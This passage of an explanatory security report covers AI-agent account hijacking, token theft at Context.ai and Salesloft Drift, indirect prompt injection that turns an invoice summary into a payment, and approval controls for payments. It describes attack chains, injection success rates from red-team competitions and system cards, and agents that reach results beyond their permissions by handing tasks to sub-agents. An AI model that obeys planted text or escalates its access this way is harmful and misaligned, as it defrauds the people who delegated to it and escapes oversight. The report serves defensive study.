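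The agent ran in a supervised mode and asked for confirmation before it created the account and again before it assigned the role. It accepted confirmations from the same conversation as the original request, so Costello gave both while posing as the administrator. Confirmation requests do not stop an attacker if the hijacked identity can approve them.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared secret and removing the agent. Customers who run the software on their own machines had to install new versions. The vulnerability database GCVE records no exploitation and classifies the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges. AppOmni warns that customers may have built equally powerful agents themselves. It recommends that they require a second factor when linking outside users to accounts, review new agents before use, and disable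 unused ones. Unused agents are a risk because Costello could start any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even if the company had never made it available in a chat channel.

### When the hijacked employee administers the tool

An ordinary user can only ask the tool to do something, but anyone who can edit the tool, such as an administrator, can change what it does for everyone.

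Shparaga and Hasson tested this on another part of Vertex AI, the Agent Engine, which runs agents written by customers. They started with permission to update an existing agent and put malicious code in one of its functions, a currency converter. When someone used the converter, the code ran and gave the researchers the token of the agent's service account. The token gave access to every chat session, the agents' stored memories and the files in the customer's storage, none of which the permission to update an agent allows someone to read. An attacker who hijacked a developer's account could therefore read the conversations of everyone who used the agents.

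Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also gained privileged access through the default permissions of an agent on this engine, as described in *Double Agents*. In response, Google recommended that customers replace the default account with one of their own that has only the rights the agent needs (Security Point Break, 2026). An attacker who can edit the agent would still control it after this change, but would get a much weaker token. Customers have to make the change themselves, so agents still running on the default account remain exposed.

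Entra ID, Microsoft's directory and login service, has a role called Agent ID Administrator for managing the identities of AI agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* found that a person with only this role could become the owner of other applications' accounts, including ones unrelated to AI, then add a credential and sign in as the application. In a demonstration, Silverfort's test user took over an application with the Global Administrator role, which gives control of the whole directory. This apparently happened because Microsoft had built agent identities on the same kind of object as other application accounts, so the permission to manage the owners of agent identities also applied to those accounts.

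Silverfort, which sells identity security, reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and on 9 April Microsoft completed a fix that stops Agent ID Administrators from managing the owners of accounts that do not belong to agents. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) advises companies to search their logs for suspicious changes of owner and new credentials on privileged accounts, since someone may have used the flaw before the fix.

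Few companies had assigned the role by then, so the number at immediate risk was probably small. But the targets were common. About 99% of the customer environments Silverfort examined had at least one privileged application account, and slightly more than half used agent identities. Entra's documentation marked the role as privileged but its administration screens did not, so a company could easily have given it to someone whose account had weaker protection than a normal administrator's.

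An attacker can control an AI tool's instructions without stealing a token from the tool. Digital Health Insights describes a test in which an AI agent from the security company CodeWall broke into the database behind Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform. The database contained Lilli's 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that determined what it recommended, which sources it cited and what it refused to answer. CodeWall said that the prompts had no access restrictions beyond the login its agent had already bypassed. An attacker could have rewritten them and changed the answers that every consultant received. CodeWall's agent got in through the database, but an attacker who hijacks the account of an administrator who can edit such prompts has the same power.

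For a tool that sends payments, the three kinds of change would do different damage. New instructions might lead the model to treat changed bank details as routine, but they affect only the model, so an enforcement point outside it would still hold a payment that broke a rule. A new connection can give the tool a stronger credential. If the attacker replaces the approver, the enforcement point sends held payments for approval to a user account the attacker controls, and the records show a proper approval. None of the tests described here included replacing the approver, so that risk is inferred from how these products work.

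Such changes can also outlast the hijack. Revoking the administrator's session stops the attacker from making further changes, but the tool keeps the attacker's instructions and approvers and applies them to honest employees' requests. A company that has recovered an administrator's account therefore also needs to compare the tool's settings with a copy from before the attack.

### Added risk or inherited risk

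Security companies disagree about whether AI tools create new risks or only pass on existing ones. Barracuda concludes from its test that assistants do not create new privileges, and that the main danger is how fast attackers can exploit existing ones. Cosgrove (2026) likewise argues that agents amplify existing risks through inherited access, in a TechRadar opinion article titled *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*.

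On the other side, JJ Milner, who runs the AI company Global Micro Solutions, argues that early assistants had the same access as the user, "nothing more, nothing less", but that agents now have identities of their own. His remark appears in *Can we manage the risks posed by AI agents?* (Francis, 2026), an article his company sponsored. *Why AI agents must be treated as privileged users* (Prince, 2026), written for the identity company Okta, adds that an agent might chain separate permissions together to reach critical information. The companies' positions fit their products. Barracuda sells protection for email accounts, where attackers exploit existing access, and Okta sells control over who and what gets access.

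Both sides can be right because they have different tools in mind. Barracuda's attackers used an assistant with on-behalf-of access, which adds no rights to a hijacked account, so "inherited" describes the rights accurately. But it understates the harm if employees can access far more than they use. A clerk may never have opened a badly protected folder of contracts, and an attacker working by hand might miss it too. Francis points out that agents quickly discover access that people don't know they have. The excess permissions were a risk before the tool arrived, but the tool makes it more likely that someone will exploit them.

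"Inherited" fits less well when the tool has access under its own identity and there is no check on each action. An agent that runs on a finance director's credentials inherits the director's rights, but an attacker who hijacks an intern's account acquires those rights through the agent. The word fits worst when a financial controller's tool approves the controller's own payments, because the company has lost a separation of duties it used to have.

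The setting for whose credentials a tool uses can decide which description fits, and sources disagree about its default in Copilot Studio. Microsoft describes the end user's credentials as the default, but *Inside Copilot Studio*, from BeyondTrust, which sells privileged access management, reports that the product often selects those of the agent's maker. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart calls the maker's credentials the default without qualification. Microsoft's article partly supports BeyondTrust, since it says the maker's credentials are the default for certain tools. A company therefore has to check each connection rather than rely on a general statement about the product.

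The setting matters even more when outsiders can reach the agent. BeyondTrust describes an agent that answers questions about a company's project tasks and is open to everyone on the company's Slack, including guest subcontractors. If the agent uses its maker's credentials, an attacker who hijacks a subcontractor's account can read whatever the agent can retrieve from the maker's projects.

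## How a compromised AI tool exposes the people who delegated to it

An attacker can also start with the AI tool and use its access to reach the people who delegated to it. The attacker can steal the credentials that the tool's maker stores for its users, which does not involve the model, or place misleading text where the tool will read it. Attackers stole credentials from Context.ai in 2026 and from Salesloft in 2025, and in both cases the damage spread to other companies.

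### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. Agents in the suite built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let them act in other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes the suite as a consumer product, separate from the company's software for businesses. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions.

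Vercel (2026) and Context.ai have each published part of what happened next:

1. In March 2026 an attacker got into Context.ai's environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Context.ai detected the intrusion, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one affected customer and shut the environment down. By then the attacker had probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to users of the suite.
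2. With one of those tokens, the attacker took over the Vercel employee's account in Google Workspace, Google's email and office software for companies.
3. The Google account gave the attacker access to the employee's Vercel account.
4. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems, then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys to other services.

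Neither company has explained how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. One plausible route is the employee's work email, since someone who controls it can often receive login links and password resets. The employee never gave Context.ai permission to read customers' variables. The union of delegated rights covers only what stolen tokens open directly, and an attacker who gets a work account this way can reach considerably more.

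Context.ai says in its *Security Update* that Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions. The remark is self-serving, since Context.ai lost the token, but the gap is real. If Vercel had required an administrator to approve outside applications, someone would at least have seen the request. A purchasing review would have missed it because Vercel had bought nothing.

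Vercel's customers can mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value afterwards, and Vercel reports that the attacker obtained only variables without this mark. Vercel also encrypts every variable in storage, as its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, stressed in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*. Encryption did not protect the unmarked variables, because the attacker was working inside Vercel's systems, which could still decrypt them. The sensitive setting helped only customers who thought to use it, and Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults.

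Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts. It told customers to replace any exposed passwords and keys, and warned that deleting a Vercel project would not be enough because a stolen database password would still work. Together with GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies, Vercel confirmed that the attacker had not tampered with the software packages it publishes for developers. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026, six months after disclosing it.

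How the attacker got into Context.ai is less certain. The security company Hudson Rock suggested password-stealing malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026, after the employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. Context.ai had not confirmed this when Help Net Security reported it in April. If Hudson Rock is right, an infected computer at one company led to the theft of credentials from another company's customers, many of whom had probably never heard of Context.ai.

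### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales enquiries, owned by the software company Salesloft. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft stored the OAuth tokens for these connections in its own cloud environment. Anyone who broke into that environment could therefore enter the businesses' Salesforce accounts. SpecterOps adds that most of these businesses probably never thought of Drift as a way into their accounts, because to them it was just an approved application.

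The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where developers store code, from March through June 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they downloaded code and added a guest user, but nobody knew how they had got in. According to SpecterOps, Salesloft also kept credentials for its AWS systems in GitHub, so access to GitHub also gave access to AWS. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the attackers then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.

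Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Google's security teams, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. They found that the attackers exported large volumes of data, including support cases and user lists, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services. Support cases are a likely place to find these because people sometimes paste passwords into requests for help. When CyberScoop published *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* later that month, Google's incident responders had not seen the attackers use the stolen credentials.

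The thefts stopped on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Some customers had connected Drift to other applications with API keys they managed themselves, and The Hacker News reports that Salesloft asked them to revoke and replace those keys.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Twenty-two had confirmed by September that the breach affected them, while Salesforce spoke in August of a "small number of customers". The true number could be anywhere from 22 to about 700, because the attackers may not have reached every organisation Google counted, and companies have little reason to announce a breach unless they must.

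Salesloft also said at first, wrongly, that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen. Because Drift had access only to the email accounts that someone had connected to it, the attackers could not open the rest of a company's mail.

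An ordinary program holding the same tokens would have exposed the same data, because the attackers did not have to trick the chat agent. AI tools matter in this kind of theft because they are more useful when connected to more systems, which encourages users to hand over tokens and makers to store them.

### Comparing the two thefts

At Vercel, one employee had given Context.ai, a product the company had not chosen, broad access to a work account. Drift's customers had given it access to Salesforce, where a single connection could expose the records of a whole sales or support department. A company looking for dangerous grants would need to search for both kinds, because a list of approved applications would include Drift but not Context.ai, and a ranking by amount of data would put one employee's account far below a Salesforce connection.

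Neither case shows how long the tokens were set to last. Drift's tokens worked for at least the ten days between the first and last known thefts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both the access and refresh tokens twelve days after the first theft.

An attacker stole tokens from Context.ai in March, but the company did not learn of the theft until 19 April, so users had no warning for at least 19 days. Shutting down the AWS environment removed the attacker from Context.ai's servers, but it did not by itself cancel the tokens already copied. CrowdStrike had been investigating during that time, yet the token theft was discovered only after Vercel shared what it knew. A company that hears of a breach at an AI supplier would therefore do better to revoke its tokens at once than to wait for the supplier to confirm they were stolen.

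The Drift theft spread quickly because a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift, a Google analyst told CyberScoop. They also automated the exports. If they reached all 700 organisations from 8 to 18 August, they averaged about 64 a day. Context.ai's suite had fewer users, and Vercel estimated that the breach may have affected hundreds of people at many organisations. But the attacker needed only one of them to reach Vercel and, through Vercel, its customers.

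Customers cannot control how many companies' tokens a supplier stores together, but they can sometimes choose a product that stores tokens elsewhere. Context.ai's business software runs in each customer's own environment, and the company says the breach did not affect it. With this design, an attacker has to break into each customer separately, but each customer has to protect its own tokens.

### An email that leads to a payment

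An attacker who cannot steal the tool's credentials may still be able to get the tool to use them, through prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues break their hypothetical case of the invoice summary that ends in a payment into six steps:

1. A user authorises the main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message containing text from an untrusted sender.
3. The text asks for an action, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
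4. The main agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the read-only limit.
5. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The service can verify which program called it, but not where the request began.

The read-only limit disappears at step 4, when a request that began with permission to read reaches a program with permission to pay. Until then, the attacker has only gotten an agent to read some text, which will happen to any agent that reads mail from outside the company.

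*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a study by the security company Arrakis Security of agents in its customers' systems. Some agents could pass a task to a second agent, which ran it with the second agent's own credentials. The first agent then received results it had no permission to produce itself, although nobody had changed its permissions.

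Because the attacker's text is misleading the main agent, the limit has to be part of something that agent cannot rewrite. Surapani and colleagues discuss credentials that let a holder add restrictions, such as a task, a recipient or an expiry time, before passing them on. In the invoice example, the sub-agent would receive a credential marked as read-only, and the payment service would reject it. This works only if the service can interpret the restriction and checks it. It also fails if the sub-agent has its own payment credential and the service accepts it without requiring proof of what the user delegated.

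The survey also proposes that the system keep two separate records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of information came from. The inbox has a dual role, so it belongs in both. With the second record, the payment service could detect at step 5 that the payment request came from an email and not from the user.

If the user had instead asked the agent to pay the invoices, the sub-agent would have needed permission to make payments, and a forged invoice with the attacker's bank details would have led to a payment within the delegated task. Preserving the read-only limit protects people who asked for a summary, but those who asked for payments need a check on the payee instead.

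The user in the example asked for a summary and can still receive one, so they may not notice anything wrong.

### How often planted text works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks that stay hidden from the user. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Participants wrote text for one item the agent would read, such as an email or a file. To win, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without any sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and omits it from the summary.

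The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

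Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, includes results for newer models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its competitions that had worked on many models and tried them in 37 scenarios. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in one attempt and a 1.0% chance in 15. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

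Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, although Gray Swan ran the tests. Anthropic turned off its own models' safeguards against prompt injection, while other developers' models may have had theirs on, which would make the real gap larger than the measured one. The result also depends on how the agent works. After 15 attempts, Fable 5.1 failed in 0.0% of cases when it called functions, which is how an invoice agent would normally make a payment, but in 4.1% when it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

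Testing with a fixed set of attacks understates the risk if attackers can adapt, so Anthropic also reports tests with attacks that people or programs had refined on Claude models. The safeguards in the last column inspect incoming text for planted instructions, and in the browser test another program also blocks dangerous actions.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
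|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Operating a screen, automated attacker | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Browsing, professional testers' attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |

The 56.87% comes from an attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because real attackers don't know the system in advance and risk detection each time they try. With the safeguards on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

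All of that attacker's successes without safeguards came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's filters can redirect requests to it when they flag possible hacking, as happened with about 64% of requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. A company that chooses a tool based on its model's test results should therefore ask which model answers flagged requests, because an attacker's text may trigger the filter.

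An attack with a low average success rate can also cause a large loss. Suppose 1,000 employees have assistants that use the same model, and an attacker sends all of them the same email. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker would mislead one assistant on average. But when Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded a second time. If a working attack succeeds half the time, a 0.1% average means that about one email in 500 works, and that email misleads around 500 assistants. These numbers are only an illustration, since they combine results from different models. They suggest that a company should plan for many assistants failing together rather than for an occasional isolated failure.

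Attacks succeeded more often in longer tasks in more realistic environments. *INFUSE* (2026), a test published in October, planted text in file names, file contents, settings and other places that agents read while working. Across 19 models and 41,824 runs, attacks succeeded an average of 19.6% of the time. No model openly refused in more than 1.0% of runs, so a company cannot rely on the agent to report an attack. Stricter standing instructions reduced one attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but sometimes made the agents worse at their ordinary work.

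The rates differ so much because the tests differ in how they chose the attacks, how many attempts they allowed and which safeguards were on. None of the tests measures the probability that a particular company's invoice agent will make a fraudulent payment, but they show that a company can't rely on the model's resistance alone to keep a stranger's email from triggering one.

### Unused agents with working credentials

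An agent can expose the people who delegated to it long after they have stopped using it. The October 2026 Arrakis Security study that Pogorelec describes covered thousands of agents over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days, but these idle agents still had their credentials and connections.

Some agents run only once a quarter, so the 60-day figure probably includes agents that are still in use. The 180-day figure is a better estimate of the number of abandoned agents, though it would still count an agent that prepares an annual report. Arrakis sells security for AI agents and studied its own customers, who may not be typical of other companies. Its chief executive's explanation is that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it".

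Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents in the study through an unsigned webhook, a web address that triggers the agent without checking who sent the request. Under the 60-day definition, 76% of enabled agents were dormant, so outsiders could start about 19% of all enabled agents this way. In some cases an attacker only needed to know the address. The agent would then run with its stored credentials, even if the employee who set it up had forgotten it.

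About 19% of the agents used keys or tokens that never expired and were written directly into their settings. Anyone who copied those settings could have used the credentials until someone revoked them, which is unlikely to happen soon if the agent has no owner. An expiry date would end such access even if everyone had forgotten about it. Someone would have to renew the credentials for agents that run on a schedule, and a missed renewal could stop a quarterly report, but that is a minor problem compared with leaving a payment or mailbox credential active for years.

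## Approval and payment rules that hold when one account is hijacked

On 20 November 2026, CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, warned companies about payment fraud that runs through the victim's own approval process. In the incidents its *Advisories* describe, attackers changed business records, or the settings that determine who approves a payment, and then let the normal process send the money. The victims included platforms that pay suppliers or partners and technology companies that support government-linked payments. The payments raised no immediate suspicion because a payment can pass every check once attackers have changed the records behind it.

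CERT-In's warning concerns AI-assisted attackers and does not say that AI tools approved any of the victims' payments. CERT-In found attackers using AI agents to scout networks and adapt exploits in investigations separate from the payment fraud. It disclosed neither the sums nor the attackers' identity, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). KBY Technologies' *CERT-In Advisory* points out that the altered records and the AI intrusions could therefore be one campaign or two. The fraud would also work against a company whose AI tool approves payments, if the tool relied on the same altered records.

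Changes to suppliers, limits and approvers need at least as much protection as payments. Suppose a company pays a supplier $40,000 a month. An attacker who makes one change to the supplier's account number receives every later payment until somebody notices, which adds up to $120,000 after three months. If the company requires approval only for payments, nobody has to review that change.

Changing the list of approvers is worse than changing bank details or payment limits, because an attacker who can appoint an approver can then get both of those changes approved. Whoever edits the list should not also request or approve payments, and a second person should confirm each edit.

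According to KBY Technologies, CERT-In recommends independently verifying changes to payees, payment instructions and approval arrangements. It also recommends that companies using an outside provider's payment system compare the provider's records with a copy that nobody can alter through that system. It warns that requiring several approvals inside one provider's system may not help if an attacker controls the system.

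### Asking a person to approve every action

Requiring a person to approve each action defends against a misled tool. If planted text in an email leads an agent to prepare a payment, no money moves until the clerk agrees, though the clerk still has to notice that something is wrong. Approval does not stop an attacker who has hijacked the clerk's account, because the attacker can press "approve" too, as Costello did in the ServiceNow test.

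Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested people on cases like this one. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows what went into the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

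The experiment had 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on six harmful and six legitimate requests, for 960 decisions in all.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
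| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped considerably. It is unclear whether the arrangement in the last row adds anything. After adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, both screens led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30.

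Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. If an attacker sent a reviewer three such requests, each with an independent 24.2% chance of approval, at least one would be approved 56% of the time. Trained finance staff might do better than the volunteers, but half the requests in the experiment were harmful, and a reviewer who sees one fraud in several thousand requests has less reason to stay alert.

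Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a larger experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who were asked to approve each action allowed 40.3% of the unrequested ones, or 32.4% excluding a fairly innocent phone call to confirm a flight, which 88.2% allowed. About a third let the agent read private messages or bank transactions that the task did not require. The simulation had no attacker, and some participants may have wanted the travel insurance the agent offered to add, so the results are weaker evidence about fraud than about how readily people accept plausible extras.

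Neither experiment measured fatigue. Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes and Yan's about 11, which is too short to reproduce a reviewer's hundredth prompt of the day. The evidence on fatigue comes from people's accounts of their own work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, which some do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Another category, with 31 reports, involved prompts with too little information to judge, such as a request to run a script with no description of what it would do. Because all the reports describe problems, they cannot show how often automatic approval ends badly. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they monitored agents depended on time, fatigue and how risky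 the task felt.

People may also overestimate how much they catch. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a better display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence. Yan's participants reported a similarly high sense of control with all three permission designs, including the one where they let through the most unrequested actions.

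### Automating the low-risk approvals

A clerk who gets 200 requests a day and spends 33 seconds on each, the median for Hossain and colleagues' best screen, spends 1.8 hours a day on approvals. That is the practical case for letting software approve routine requests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes matching the strictness of oversight to the task, with tighter control over irreversible actions, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, than over a draft. It also treats how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue as an open question.

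Yan's experiment offers some support. For a second group of 44 people, a language model reviewed each action first. It let eight of the 18 actions run without asking the user, so prompts fell from 18 to ten, and those ten covered all seven unrequested actions. Average supervision time fell from 142 to 120 seconds, and the agent completed about as many of the requested actions as before.

But the people in this group approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. Their decisions were no better even though the model had removed much of the routine work and seven out of ten of the remaining prompts deserved a refusal. Both groups saw the same descriptions of the actions, so a screen that explained why the model had referred an action might have helped.

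A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Part of this gap may arise because people who had chosen "never" for an action saw no prompts for it and so were not counted. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect that fewer prompts will make people more careful, so a company should justify automation by the time it saves.

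It also requires someone or something to decide which actions are low-risk. Yan tested a language model that sorted software functions by their consequences, using the functions' names and descriptions. The sorting failed to stop 14% of the functions in categories a user had forbidden. Referring doubtful cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model made many of its mistakes with high confidence. None of the descriptions were deliberately misleading, as an attacker's might be. Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result, as in the auditor example.

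Software can be trusted more to block actions than to approve them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file, without relying on the agent's account of its work. It caught 89.2% of 120 harmful steps. For one agent, blocking whatever the monitor flagged or could not assess reduced the share of harmful actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to legitimate work.

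### Approval above a value threshold

The simplest way to separate routine payments from risky ones is by amount. If a person must review any payment over $50,000, a hijacked account or a misled tool can't send $2 million in one transfer unseen. A single payment of $48,000 would still go through without review, and so would ten of them unless the company also sets a cumulative limit.

*Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Microsoft's researchers found more than a million emails in which fake chief executives told accounts departments to pay false invoices of nearly $50,000 each. Microsoft does not say that the senders chose the amount to avoid a review, but the invoices would have avoided one at a company with a $50,000 threshold.

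Thresholds also miss the changes CERT-In warns about. Changing a supplier's account number involves no dollar amount, so a rule based only on amounts never sends the change for approval.

### Two people, and what makes them independent

With two human approvers, an attacker who hijacks one account cannot complete a payment alone. How much this adds depends on how easily the attacker can get both accounts, or can get one honest person to approve a dishonest request. The second approver is independent only if they do not share any of the following with the first:

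- The account. If a manager lends approval rights to the controller during a holiday, the records show two roles but one login can perform both.
- The device. Malicious software on a computer that both people use can act in both sessions.
- The administrator. Someone who can reset both passwords, or replace either approver, can take both parts. An attacker who hijacks that person's account can do the same.
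- The information source. Two people who check a payment against the same altered supplier record will both find that it matches.

Separate accounts and devices do not guarantee independent judgement. Tomašev and colleagues describe the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for differences in rank so steep that junior staff do not voice their concerns. A junior accountant who receives a request that the finance director has already approved may well approve it without question. Having the junior person decide first would probably help.

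Draft guidelines from the Reserve Bank of India would have a "trusted person" help confirm bank customers' large digital payments, according to the newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). This form of two-person approval protects a customer whose account is hijacked only if the hijacker cannot use that account to name a new trusted person.

### An AI tool as one of the two

An AI tool used as a second approver would catch many duplicate invoices and wrong totals, because it can compare every invoice with the purchase order without getting tired. It is much weaker against someone using a hijacked account that can direct it or change the records it reads. Tomašev and colleagues add that an AI agent may be reluctant to reject a request because it tends to please and to follow instructions.

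Planted text is also a problem if one AI tool prepares the payment and another approves it, because both will read the supplier's invoice. If both run on the same model, text that misleads the first has a good chance of misleading the second, so the second check may add little protection.

A company can avoid most of this risk by letting the tool put a payment on hold but never release one. A misled or hijacked tool could then delay a genuine payment or fail to raise an alarm, but a person would still have to approve every transfer. The remaining danger is that the person checks less carefully because the tool has found nothing wrong.

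The hypothetical controller from earlier can edit suppliers' bank details, request payments, and direct an AI tool that approves and sends up to $50,000. The table shows the results of the independence test for that tool and two human alternatives.

| Second approver | Separate account | Separate device | Separate administrator | Separate information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tool | In name only, because the controller's account directs it | Yes | Only if the controller cannot edit its settings | No, it reads the record the controller can edit |
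| A second manager who checks the supplier record | Yes | Yes, if each uses their own computer | Often not, if one IT team manages both accounts | No |
| A second manager who phones the supplier on a number from the original contract | Yes | Yes, if each uses their own computer | Often not, if one IT team manages both accounts | Yes |

The middle row shows that the company's old process was weaker than it looked. An attacker using the controller's account could have changed the bank details and requested $48,000. An honest second manager who only compared the request with the supplier record would have approved it, so the attacker would not have needed the second account. Two accounts are much harder to hijack than one, but this protects the company only if the second manager has another way to find out that the details are false.

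### Calling a known number

Phoning the supplier is another way to check a change of bank details. The employee asks whether the supplier really has a new account and reads back the number. This defeats attacks that use a forged email, a hijacked mailbox or a hijacked controller, because none of these gives the attacker control of the supplier's phone.

Calling a supplier to confirm new bank details fails if the attacker supplied the phone number. Emails announcing new details often include a number to call, and anyone who can edit the bank account number in the supplier's record can probably edit the phone number too. The number should come from a source that predates the request and sits outside the payment system, such as the signed contract. An incoming call doesn't confirm the change, because anyone can call and claim to be the supplier.

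An employee other than the controller should make the call and record the answer from their own account. Otherwise, an attacker with the controller's account can tick the "verified" box without calling anyone. The call also cannot help if the fraudster works for the supplier or the supplier was fake from the start, so a company has to check new suppliers separately.

With this rule in place, the controller's company could keep much of its automation. Suppose an employee in purchasing has to confirm every new or changed bank account by phone, and the AI tool can pay only confirmed accounts. An attacker who hijacked the controller's login could still have the tool send $48,000, but only to a genuine supplier, who could return it. The company can leave small payments to the tool because someone whom the controller doesn't control has checked where they go.

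### Waiting before the first payment

A delay before the first payment to a new account gives people time to discover a false change. In the earlier example, the attacker could take up to $1.2 million in the four hours the company needed to notice the fraud. With a 24-hour delay, none of that money leaves if the company still notices within four hours.

A delay helps only if the company can detect the fraud before the money leaves. If it normally discovers fraud because a payment is missing, the delay only postpones the loss. Someone has to check the changes before payment. The company can notify the supplier of the change using the old contact details, and send a list of pending changes to someone outside the payments team.

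In a campaign that CERT-In calls Crafty Falcon, attackers have increasingly struck Indian financial companies at weekends and on holidays, IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports. If an attacker changes an account number at 6 pm on a Friday, a 24-hour delay ends on Saturday evening, when the office may be empty, while a delay of two working days lasts until Tuesday evening. The Hacker News quotes CERT-In's finding that AI tools had cut the time from first access to final impact from days to a few hours in a financially motivated campaign. A delay removes much of the benefit of that speed, because the attacker must stay undetected until it ends.

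An attacker can still wait out the delay, or first submit a $10 payment, which attracts little attention while it is held, and send the large one afterwards. To prevent this, the company could keep payments to the new payee account under a low limit until someone has confirmed the account by phone. Genuine suppliers will sometimes be paid late, and for urgent payments the company needs an exception that the hijacked account can't grant.

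### Binding an approval to one exact payment

An approver can make the right decision and still see the wrong payment go out, if a compromised tool changes the order after the approval. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol that prevents this. A separate program, the custodian, holds the payment credential, and the agent never receives it. For a payment of $48,000, the protocol works as follows:

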